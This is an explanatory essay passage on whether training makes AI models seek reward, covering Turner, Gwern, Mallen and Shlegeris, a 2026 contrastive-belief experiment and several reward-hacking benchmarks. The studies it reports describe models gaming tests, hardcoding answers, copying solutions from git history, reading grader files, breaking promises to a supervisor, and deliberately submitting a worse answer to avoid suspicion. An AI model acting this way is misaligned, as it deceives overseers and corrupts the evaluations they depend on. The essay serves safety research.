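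Carlsmith argues that the AI's concept of honesty need not match ours exactly. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. Two people may also disagree about honesty in strange hypothetical cases, and others can still trust them both. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats well enough in unfamiliar photographs even though it makes some mistakes no person would make. Finding the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because the search favours images that exploit flaws in the classifier's concept of a cat. Carlsmith thinks rejecting dishonest plans is more like recognising cats in photographs.

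If a guard is averse to dishonesty but also has a strong reason to obtain REWARD, it will search for plans that pass its own honesty check, and some may pass because the check is flawed. For example, a guard that refuses to tamper with the camera might leave a door open for a thief who will. Carlsmith discusses this problem, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour". He also notes that the aversion must have the right strength. A large enough reward will overcome an aversion that is too weak, but one that is too strong may make the guard refuse useful work, even cleaning the lens.

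Carlsmith cites the behaviour of current models as evidence that such motives can be taught. Fairly simple training has made them helpful and mostly honest, including in many situations unlike those in training. When they have misbehaved, they have usually been pursuing goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He doesn't regard this as proof. Some transcripts of models' reasoning strike him as the work of a strange and alien mind, and he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on such a mind to refuse power would be extremely dangerous. Experiments that test what trained models pursue provide more direct evidence.

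The objection about concepts is the most likely of these to be right, because it proposes how understanding could affect what an AI does. Loosemore and Pinker simply assume that it would. But when Carlsmith compares safe behaviour with recognising cats, he explicitly sets aside inaccurate training data. He assumes that the cats were labelled correctly, whereas the vault's overseer has labelled some of the thefts as successes.

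## Does training produce an AI that wants reward?

A guard trained by an overseer who marks thefts as successes won't necessarily learn to want those marks. Alexander calls the guard a "reward-getting machine", which combines a claim about how training works with a claim about what the guard wants. By design, training favours behaviour that scored well, but the trained guard may or may not choose its actions for the sake of the score.

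Suppose training has produced a guard that lets thieves tape photographs to the camera lens. At least three motives could explain this, and they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

| What drives the guard | A thief covers the lens | The guard learns that the overseer now weighs the pedestal | The REWARD lever is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of ignoring people near the camera | Lets him | Lets him | Ignores it |
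| Wanting a diamond on the screen | Lets him | Lets him | Ignores it |
| Wanting REWARD | Lets him | Stops him | Pulls it |
| Wanting the diamond safe (intended) | Stops him | Stops him | Ignores it |

Alexander's main point depends only on the claim about training, because the first three guards all lose the diamond and all earn REWARD for it. The guard's motive matters for predicting what it will do next. A guard acting only from habit would not invent a new forgery, however intelligent it was, but a guard that wanted either REWARD or the picture would use all its intelligence to find one.

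### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an AI with reward will probably not make reward its main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward.

His argument concerns what reward does to a network. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of training by trial and error, an AI takes action *a* in situation *s* and earns reward *R*. The procedure then changes each of the AI's internal numbers θ by

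Δθ = α × *R* × ∂ log π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ,

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the AI gave to that action and α sets the size of the step. A positive *R* makes the action more likely in similar situations. But *R* is only a multiplier in this formula, and the network need never receive it as information. In Turner's image, reward "chisels" grooves into the network.

Turner gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would strengthen that thought instead. He accepts that people can come to care about reward in this way, but thoughts about reward have to influence decisions before reward can strengthen them.

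He also imagines a robot that learns to put away trash because a person presses a button whenever it does. Eventually the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and leave it caring less about trash. A robot that cares about trash therefore has a reason not to press it, much as Soares's AI has a reason to resist correction.

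In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward, Turner argues that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

This answer is sound, but it does little to protect the diamond. As long as nothing fools the overseer, every reward comes with a safe diamond. Once she rewards a theft because the camera still shows the diamond in place, only that picture has accompanied every reward. Turner's reasoning then suggests that training would produce a guard that wants the picture, or one with habits that produce it, and either guard would let the thief leave.

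Turner recognises that some algorithms do make an agent maximise reward. One is value iteration, which Farquhar and colleagues used for their first camera-blocking agent. Such an agent would cross the world to take drugs if they were rewarding enough. Real AIs don't explore every possibility as value iteration does, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly instead of using a model of the world to plan.

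### Gwern's two arms

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that the argument fails even within this limit, because a training method that doesn't plan can produce an AI that plans. His example is a choice between two arms, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. A simple network with no input learns to choose the left arm. If the rewards are swapped after training ends, it keeps choosing left, as Turner would expect.

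The same training method can teach something different to a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. When the payouts swap, this network chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switches, without further training. If the payouts swap every 100 choices, always choosing left earns 50% of the available reward, while a network that switches after five failures earns 95%. Training therefore favours the network that tracks reward.

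Gwern makes a similar point about evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go. What is true of a training method may not be true of the system it produces.

The example proves that training *can* produce an agent that pursues reward, and it suggests that this is likely when payouts vary and the network has information about them. Neither condition holds for Alexander's guard, because the overseer always scores the camera image, so a fixed habit works as well as any other strategy. Both conditions hold for a language model if it trains on thousands of tasks with different graders (the programs, models or people that score its output) and can find clues about each grader in its instructions or files. Turner's argument therefore fits the guard better than it fits today's AI.

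An agent that can plan for reward won't necessarily make reward its main concern. Participants in the debate pointed out that people plan with sophisticated models of the world, yet many say they wouldn't leave their families for a machine that gave them perfect experiences.

### Optimising reward and gaming a specification

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tests often enough that people asked Turner whether this had refuted him. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. In reward optimisation, an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest number. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. He thought almost all the cases observed so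 far were specification gaming.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the term differently, into two meanings. The first is undesired behaviour that training reinforced because the reward function scored it highly. The second is cheating on a task in the model's instructions. The two often go together, but a model can do one without the other.

In Turner's terms, putting a photograph on the lens is specification gaming, because it changes what the overseer sees and leaves the lever alone. The difference between specification gaming and optimising reward is not always so clear. Readers raised the case of an AI that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to return zero. One of them classed the timer as an input to the reward function, "akin to a camera". By that standard, the diamond can disappear without the AI optimising reward in Turner's sense.

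Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's prediction that AIs will rarely tamper with the reward mechanism. As he acknowledges, the experiment doesn't test whether an AI chooses ordinary actions because they will earn reward, and different motives can produce the same action. Even an AI that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward for the sake of some other goal.

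Turner has also become less confident than he was in 2022. He had argued that a desire for reward would have to form early in training, before an AI knew what reward was. He withdrew this argument because language models learn about reward from human writing before anyone trains them with it, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. That writing also includes descriptions of clever AIs as always wanting reward, which the models may come to imitate. He now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

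He still predicts that standard training will not produce a reward optimizer on its own, and he has said what would prove him wrong. A credible published result would have to show all of the following:

- When the choice is clear, the AI takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
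- The AI tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

In the vault example, a guard that deliberately faked the picture to obtain reward would meet the last condition, because it would be deceiving whoever assigns the reward. A guard that faked the picture out of habit would not meet it, even though the overseer would lose the same diamond.

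### Several motives, one score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) brings these possibilities into one framework. It defines a cognitive pattern as any computation in an AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will control an AI after training, one draws a causal diagram and traces how each pattern's actions affect its own future influence.

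Mallen and Shlegeris apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. They describe three kinds of motive that would earn as much reward as possible:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something closely connected with it, such as keeping their influence over the AI's behaviour.
- **Schemers** want some distant result, such as a world full of paperclips, and seek reward so that they will still have influence when they can act on that aim.
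- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower motives, such as passing the tests and pleasing the reward model, which add up to the same behaviour.

If the reward is flawed, an agent with the intended motive earns less than one that wants reward. An agent that only wants to write correct code loses points whenever a test is wrong, just as a guard that only wants to keep the diamond safe loses points when the camera fails.

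Training can stop favouring a motive when the AI gets better at acting on it. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number in the log files. While it can raise that number only by passing the tests, doing so also raises the reward used in training, and training strengthens the motive. Once it learns to edit the log without affecting that reward, acting on the motive no longer earns reward.

Which motive an AI ends up with depends both on how likely each motive is from the start and on how much reward it earns. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the intended motive starts out 20 times as likely as reward-seeking. If training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 4, the intended motive is still 5 times as likely as reward-seeking. If the factor is 100, reward-seeking becomes 5 times as likely as the intended motive.

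Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the considerations conflict. A single motive that covers every task may be simpler than a bundle of motives, but habits are faster than reasoning about reward. Many distant goals could lead to scheming, which makes scheming more likely if each goal has some chance of arising. But a schemer also needs extra reasoning to connect its goal with reward, and that reasoning may fade if training never requires it.

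The framework's one fairly definite prediction, which agrees with Gwern's example, is that reward-seeking should grow if developers train an AI on enough different tasks. The AI has no habit suited to a new kind of task, but it may know what the grader would reward. Acting on that knowledge scores well, so training strengthens reward-seeking. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a few narrow motives might be enough to score well.

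### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment that measures this directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does. This definition covers models that want reward for its own sake and those that want it as a means to something else.

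To change the model's beliefs about what the grader prefers, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though some claim were true. They did not simply state the preference in the prompt, because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise a test. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

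The researchers began with style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list in the programming language Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts using them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support European law, and started using comprehensions.

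To exclude this explanation, the researchers made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader *G* prefers feature *f* and that another authority *D*, such as the leadership, prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. The other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy's work shows the feature, then

grader gap = *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*).

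Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%. The gap is +80 percentage points, and the model follows the grader. If the rates are reversed, the gap is −80 points and the model follows the leadership. A model influenced by neither has a gap of zero. Because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to change, the researchers also compared the rates' log-odds, log[*R*/(1 − *R*)].

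They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run in the lineage of OpenAI's model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered four authorities: the grader, the leadership, users, and a fictional European law that served as a control. Covering every combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

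Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The researchers put the probability of a real increase at more than 99.9% for all three pairings. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything it read. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

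### Keeping a promise

The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the main test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool.

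| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers say they selected, the late model writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then writes "Would grader mark that as a pass?", concludes that the grader would not, and makes a promise it intends to break.

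The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so telling it that the grader valued completion changed little. Telling it that the grader valued honesty made it mostly honest. These results would fit a model that already assumed graders reward finished work, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

In a second test, the model was under pressure to falsify figures in regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

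### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they thought they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but it could also mean that the method is sometimes wrong.

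Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, provided a more independent check. It had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the test files. On the comprehension measure, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already reported that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader.

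The rise might instead occur because later checkpoints remember the documents better, and they did mention the documents more often in their reasoning. The rise remained when the researchers counted only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. But on the ten evaluations they had added to their original four, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

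The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They describe intermediate checkpoints without safety training, which the released o3 did have. In the forum discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expected that invented documents might stop working on more capable models, which could detect that the claims conflict with their other knowledge.

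### Does this refute Turner?

The experiment doesn't meet Turner's test. Breaking the promise lets the model complete the task, so the model never has to choose between the task and the reward. The model also doesn't try to alter the reward signal. The experiment comes closer to meeting Turner's requirement that the behaviour come from standard training, because the sensitivity to the grader grew during an ordinary run and the researchers added only beliefs about who preferred what.

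A smaller test in the same project is closer to the choice Turner describes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4. Across the project's evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, well below Turner's 70%. Many of those actions involved no tampering.

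Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a model that has only learned habits. The two copies came from the same checkpoint, so they had the same habits, but they behaved very differently because they had different beliefs about the grader. Reward-seeking in this weaker sense did arise in training and grew stronger as it continued. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* assesses current models in general similarly, describing their misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the pursuit of good scores.

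A vault guard like the late checkpoint would be safer than one with a fixed habit if the overseer truthfully told it that she would weigh the pedestal, but more dangerous if it learned that she had stopped weighing it.

### How a reward-seeker passes the test

The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, while the other copy kept it 13% of the time. Testing only the first copy would have missed this difference. Most tests of honesty have the same limitation, because a model that recognises the test can guess that the grader rewards honesty.

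A good test result may therefore be very weak evidence about motive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a reward-seeker, and that reward-seekers and honest models each pass a test 98% of the time. After the model passes, the developer should still put the chance at 20%. A more capable reward-seeker is also better at working out what the test is for. When the researchers stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, some models identified them as a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

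Further training may not help. If developers punish a reward-seeker for dishonesty, it may learn only that graders punish dishonesty in situations like that one. This is the same problem as the direct translator and the human simulator, but here the fact hidden from developers is the model's reason for giving a correct answer.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses an "honest test" that a reward-seeker ought to fail. Developers give an AI real control over its own reward inside an isolated computer and tell it the truth about the arrangement. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then decide not to use the AI. But the AI has to believe the offer, and it may reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt and retrain it.

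The test also misses an AI that wants to keep its influence, since such an AI would give up the reward to avoid discovery. If developers train against the test, they may teach a reward-seeker to distrust the offer, or replace it with an influence-seeker that is harder to detect. They can avoid this by using the test only for measurement, but then they must accept bad results, which is difficult for a company racing its competitors.

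### Models that notice their graders

Reward-seeking requires a model to think about its grader. Anthropic has looked for such thoughts in its own models and describes several cases in its system cards, the reports it publishes about each model's abilities and risks. Højmark and colleagues cite early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. In another case, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

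A model can also represent its grader internally without writing about it. By monitoring internal activity, Anthropic found signs of this in about 5% of the Opus 4.8 training episodes it sampled, including some where the prompt did not mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and the difference grew during training.

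A model can know that its work will be graded without trying to satisfy the grader, just as a student can know that an examiner will read her essay and still write what she believes. According to passages from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card quoted in the forum discussion, the model usually had only a passive belief that its work would be graded, though in some cases it seemed to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader.

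Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity corresponding to this awareness of the grader while the model worked, to test whether it affected behaviour. The model's reward fell, so the awareness had been helping it score well. But its behaviour changed mostly in superficial ways, such as showing fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. The same activity was weaker when the model worked for real users. Making training tasks look more like real use also changed some of these habits but reduced the awareness only modestly, so the awareness cannot be their only cause.

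## Do more capable models game their tests more or less often?

Researchers can count how often a model scores well without doing the work, whatever motives training gave it. The count should fall as models improve if greater capability solves evaluation problems, and rise if capability mainly helps models find tricks. Researchers reported both trends in 2026, sometimes for the same company's models a few months apart.

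### Early cases, 2017 to 2024

A real counterpart of the faked camera image appeared years before Alexander's essay. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of training from human comparisons, developed with DeepMind. About 900 choices between pairs of short clips were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of them instead, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The robot needed very little capability to cause this problem, and the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the human judges estimate depth.

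In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents game flawed rewards more. They built four simulated environments with slightly wrong rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the network or the length of training. In one environment, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was to keep the average journey time short, but the reward was the average speed of the traffic. Small networks let the car join, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road because joining would slow the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never completed its journey.

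More capable agents in these environments often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse by the intended measure. Sometimes behaviour changed abruptly at a particular level of capability. A developer who tested only the smaller network would have seen the car drive as intended.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with human judges in 2024. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a language model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about long texts and 18% for programming problems. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, with real people instead of a simulated overseer.

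These older results suggest that capability makes the problem worse. But Pan and colleagues chose rewards they knew were flawed, and Wen's judges worked under time pressure, so neither experiment measures how often the problem arises in ordinary use. By 2026, researchers could look for it in AI agents that write software and use tools.

### Programs that pass only the visible tests

A developer who asks an AI agent for 50,000 lines of code can't read them all, so they rely on automatic tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far such tests can mislead, using 30 programming tasks that range from a small program that reads a data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

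For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. These tests check one feature at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test asks for all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, and the reference program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues define

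reward hacking gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but it never reached zero.

Larger tasks produced larger gaps. The abstract gives an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27, and this figure is for the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Still, the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

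When every model scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100 minus the hidden score, so finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is almost the same as finding that they write better programs. Suppose one agent passes 98% of the visible tests and 40% of the hidden ones, while an agent that programs better passes 98% and 85%. Their gaps are 58 and 13 points, even if both did their honest best.

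The measure combines deliberate gaming with other kinds of failure. One agent gamed the tests deliberately when asked to write a compiler for the programming language C. It used an existing compiler to work out what each visible test program should output, and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In the database task, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, and they found that failures of this kind were far more common than deliberate exploits.

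SpecBench's clearest example of a gap between visible and hidden test scores without gaming is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, although nobody had developed it against SpecBench. Almost all of the difference came from programs containing errors, which a C compiler should reject. The test suite used during development contained only valid programs, so neither the AI nor its supervisors had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

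SpecBench is therefore some evidence that capability helps. The stronger agents built better software even though doing so barely raised their scores on the visible tests, presumably because they made better use of the specification. An agent that is already trying to do what the user asked can use additional skill to do it better. But greater capability doesn't help the developer tell good software from bad, since the visible scores of the strongest and weakest models are nearly the same.

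Having the same agent do more work helped less than using a better agent. The program that returned stored answers came from a search that kept trying new versions and selected the one with the highest visible score. An earlier version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search chose one that compiled nothing instead. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The gap between success on the public measure and success in real use grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

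### Shortcuts within reach

Another method is to leave a shortcut available and record whether an agent takes it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), also published in May, gave 13 models tasks such as searching through records of a computer failure or training a small prediction model. The agents could run commands and read files, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. Thaman then used fixed rules to search the record of each run for forbidden actions, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the results of a step. Thaman checked 50 of the flagged runs and found that 47 had been flagged correctly.

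In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find identifiers in a large log file. The honest method took about eight commands. The model instead listed the folder's contents, noticed a file that the grader used, and copied the answers in two commands. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

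The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Across all 13 models, this share correlated only weakly with success on the same tasks (about 0.26). Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no exploits, while o3 succeeded almost as often, 87.9%, and exploited a shortcut in 11.8% of runs.

Training seems to matter more than capability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and their initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, though their success rates were similar, at 77.8% and 81.2%. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o took shortcuts in 0.9% of cases, while the four models that OpenAI trained more heavily by reinforcement learning to reason before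 answering did so in 6.8% to 11.8%. Thaman warns that the DeepSeek comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the two models differ in all of their later training.

The samples are modest. Each model attempted 40 sets of tasks with six steps each, plus 35 longer chains. Counting each step and each chain once gives about 275 observations per model, so V3's figure represents one or two exploits and R1-Zero's about 38. That difference is too large to be chance, but a model that scored zero could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%.

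Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve honestly, with more data and tighter limits, and left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution now took 23 commands instead of 12. All 13 models exploited shortcuts more often, including the two Claude models that had not exploited any before (now 1.8% for Sonnet and 1.2% for Opus). The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the agreement across all 13 models is hard to dismiss. The result fits the Alignment Research Center's condition that the danger arises when tampering is easier than achieving the real goal.

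Among these models, greater capability did not eliminate gaming or reliably cause it. A model that never takes a shortcut on easy work may still take one when the work exceeds its skill. A more capable model would reach that point only on harder work, but people tend to give more capable models harder work.

### Copied answers in newer releases

The most direct comparison of successive models is *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed one of five well-known benchmarks for AI agents to find out which passes the agents had earned.

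The researchers used language models as judges and counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a specific trick, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a link between the trick and the grade. Undeserved passes without this evidence went into a separate category. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

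To make the comparison fairer, they counted only tasks that all of a company's compared models had passed, with smaller sets for some of the newest models. The table shows the results for two of the benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix or extend real software, and in Terminal-Bench, they complete tasks at a command line. The last column gives the range of underlying rates compatible with the count.

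| Benchmark | Model, oldest first | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 1 of 78 | 1.3% | 0.2–6.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 78 | 12.8% | 7.1–22.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0–5.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 1.9% | 0.5–6.7% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68.3% | 58.8–76.4% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–3.9% |
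| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24.5% | 14.6–38.1% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73.5% | 59.7–83.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11.1% | 4.4–25.3% |

The tenfold rise on Terminal-Bench, from 1.28% to 12.82%, comes from nine additional tasks. It is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Anthropic's figures on the same benchmark are one, three, one and two violations among 67 tasks for four successive models, which is too few to show any trend. The changes on SWE-Bench Pro are much too large to be due to chance.

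Most of the violations on SWE-Bench Pro came from access to git history, a record of every version of a project. In each task, the agent has to make a change that the software's real developers had already made. The folder given to the agent often included the history containing that change, so the agent could look it up and copy it.

On 25 of the 49 tasks, Fable 5 broke the rules where the older Opus 4.7 had passed without a violation, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why Fable 5 did this so often. The comparison may understate the increase, because Opus 4.7 had more chances to be caught. It made three attempts at each task while Fable 5 made one, and Luo and colleagues counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt broke the rules.

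The copying also made benchmark scores misleading. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks it tried (74%), while the newer Fable 5.1 passed only 36 (51%). But 39 of Fable 5's passes involved violations, compared with 4 of Fable 5.1's. Excluding those passes reverses the ranking, leaving Fable 5 with 13 and Fable 5.1 with 32. Fable 5 might have solved some of the excluded tasks without violations if it had tried, so 13 doesn't measure its skill.

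Fable 5.1 had a lower violation rate than Fable 5 even on the same tasks. A model that stops copying may fail the task and drop out of the count, which could make its violation rate misleadingly low. Luo and colleagues therefore looked only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of those, or 66.7%, compared with 11.1% for Fable 5.1.

Across all five benchmarks, violations involving git history dropped from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers do not credit better alignment for the drop, because they used records of earlier test runs in which agents' access to the git history and the internet varied. The newest models may have been more honest, or they may have had fewer opportunities to break the rules.

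The rise in violations matters more to the vault argument than the later fall. Over several generations, models became better at programming and also more often took answers they were not supposed to use. The fall shows that this trend isn't inevitable. Something in the models or their surroundings changed within months, and it probably wasn't a general increase in intelligence, since earlier increases had come with more violations.

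### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Zhao and colleagues count every shortfall on hidden tests, including honest mistakes. Thaman counts forbidden actions in the record, whether or not the agent understood that they were forbidden. Luo and colleagues also require evidence of intent. This choice can change the size of a trend even within one set of data. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex had 2 violations and another 29 undeserved passes with too little evidence of deliberate gaming, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 71 violations and 2 such passes. Violations alone grew about 35-fold, while the rate of all undeserved passes grew from 29.8% to 70.2%, a little more than double.

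Capability can also affect gaming in two opposite ways. A better model is more likely to find a trick but less likely to need one. Suppose that a model games a test only when it can't do the task honestly and happens to find a trick. With invented figures:

| | Does the task honestly | Finds a trick when stuck | Games the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| Better model | 60% | 90% | 36% |
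| Strong model | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| Strong model, harder task | 60% | 100% | 40% |

Gaming increases with capability between the first two models and decreases between the next two, so researchers who compared only one pair would reach a conclusion that was right for that pair but not for the other. The last row shows how gaming can return when the work gets harder.

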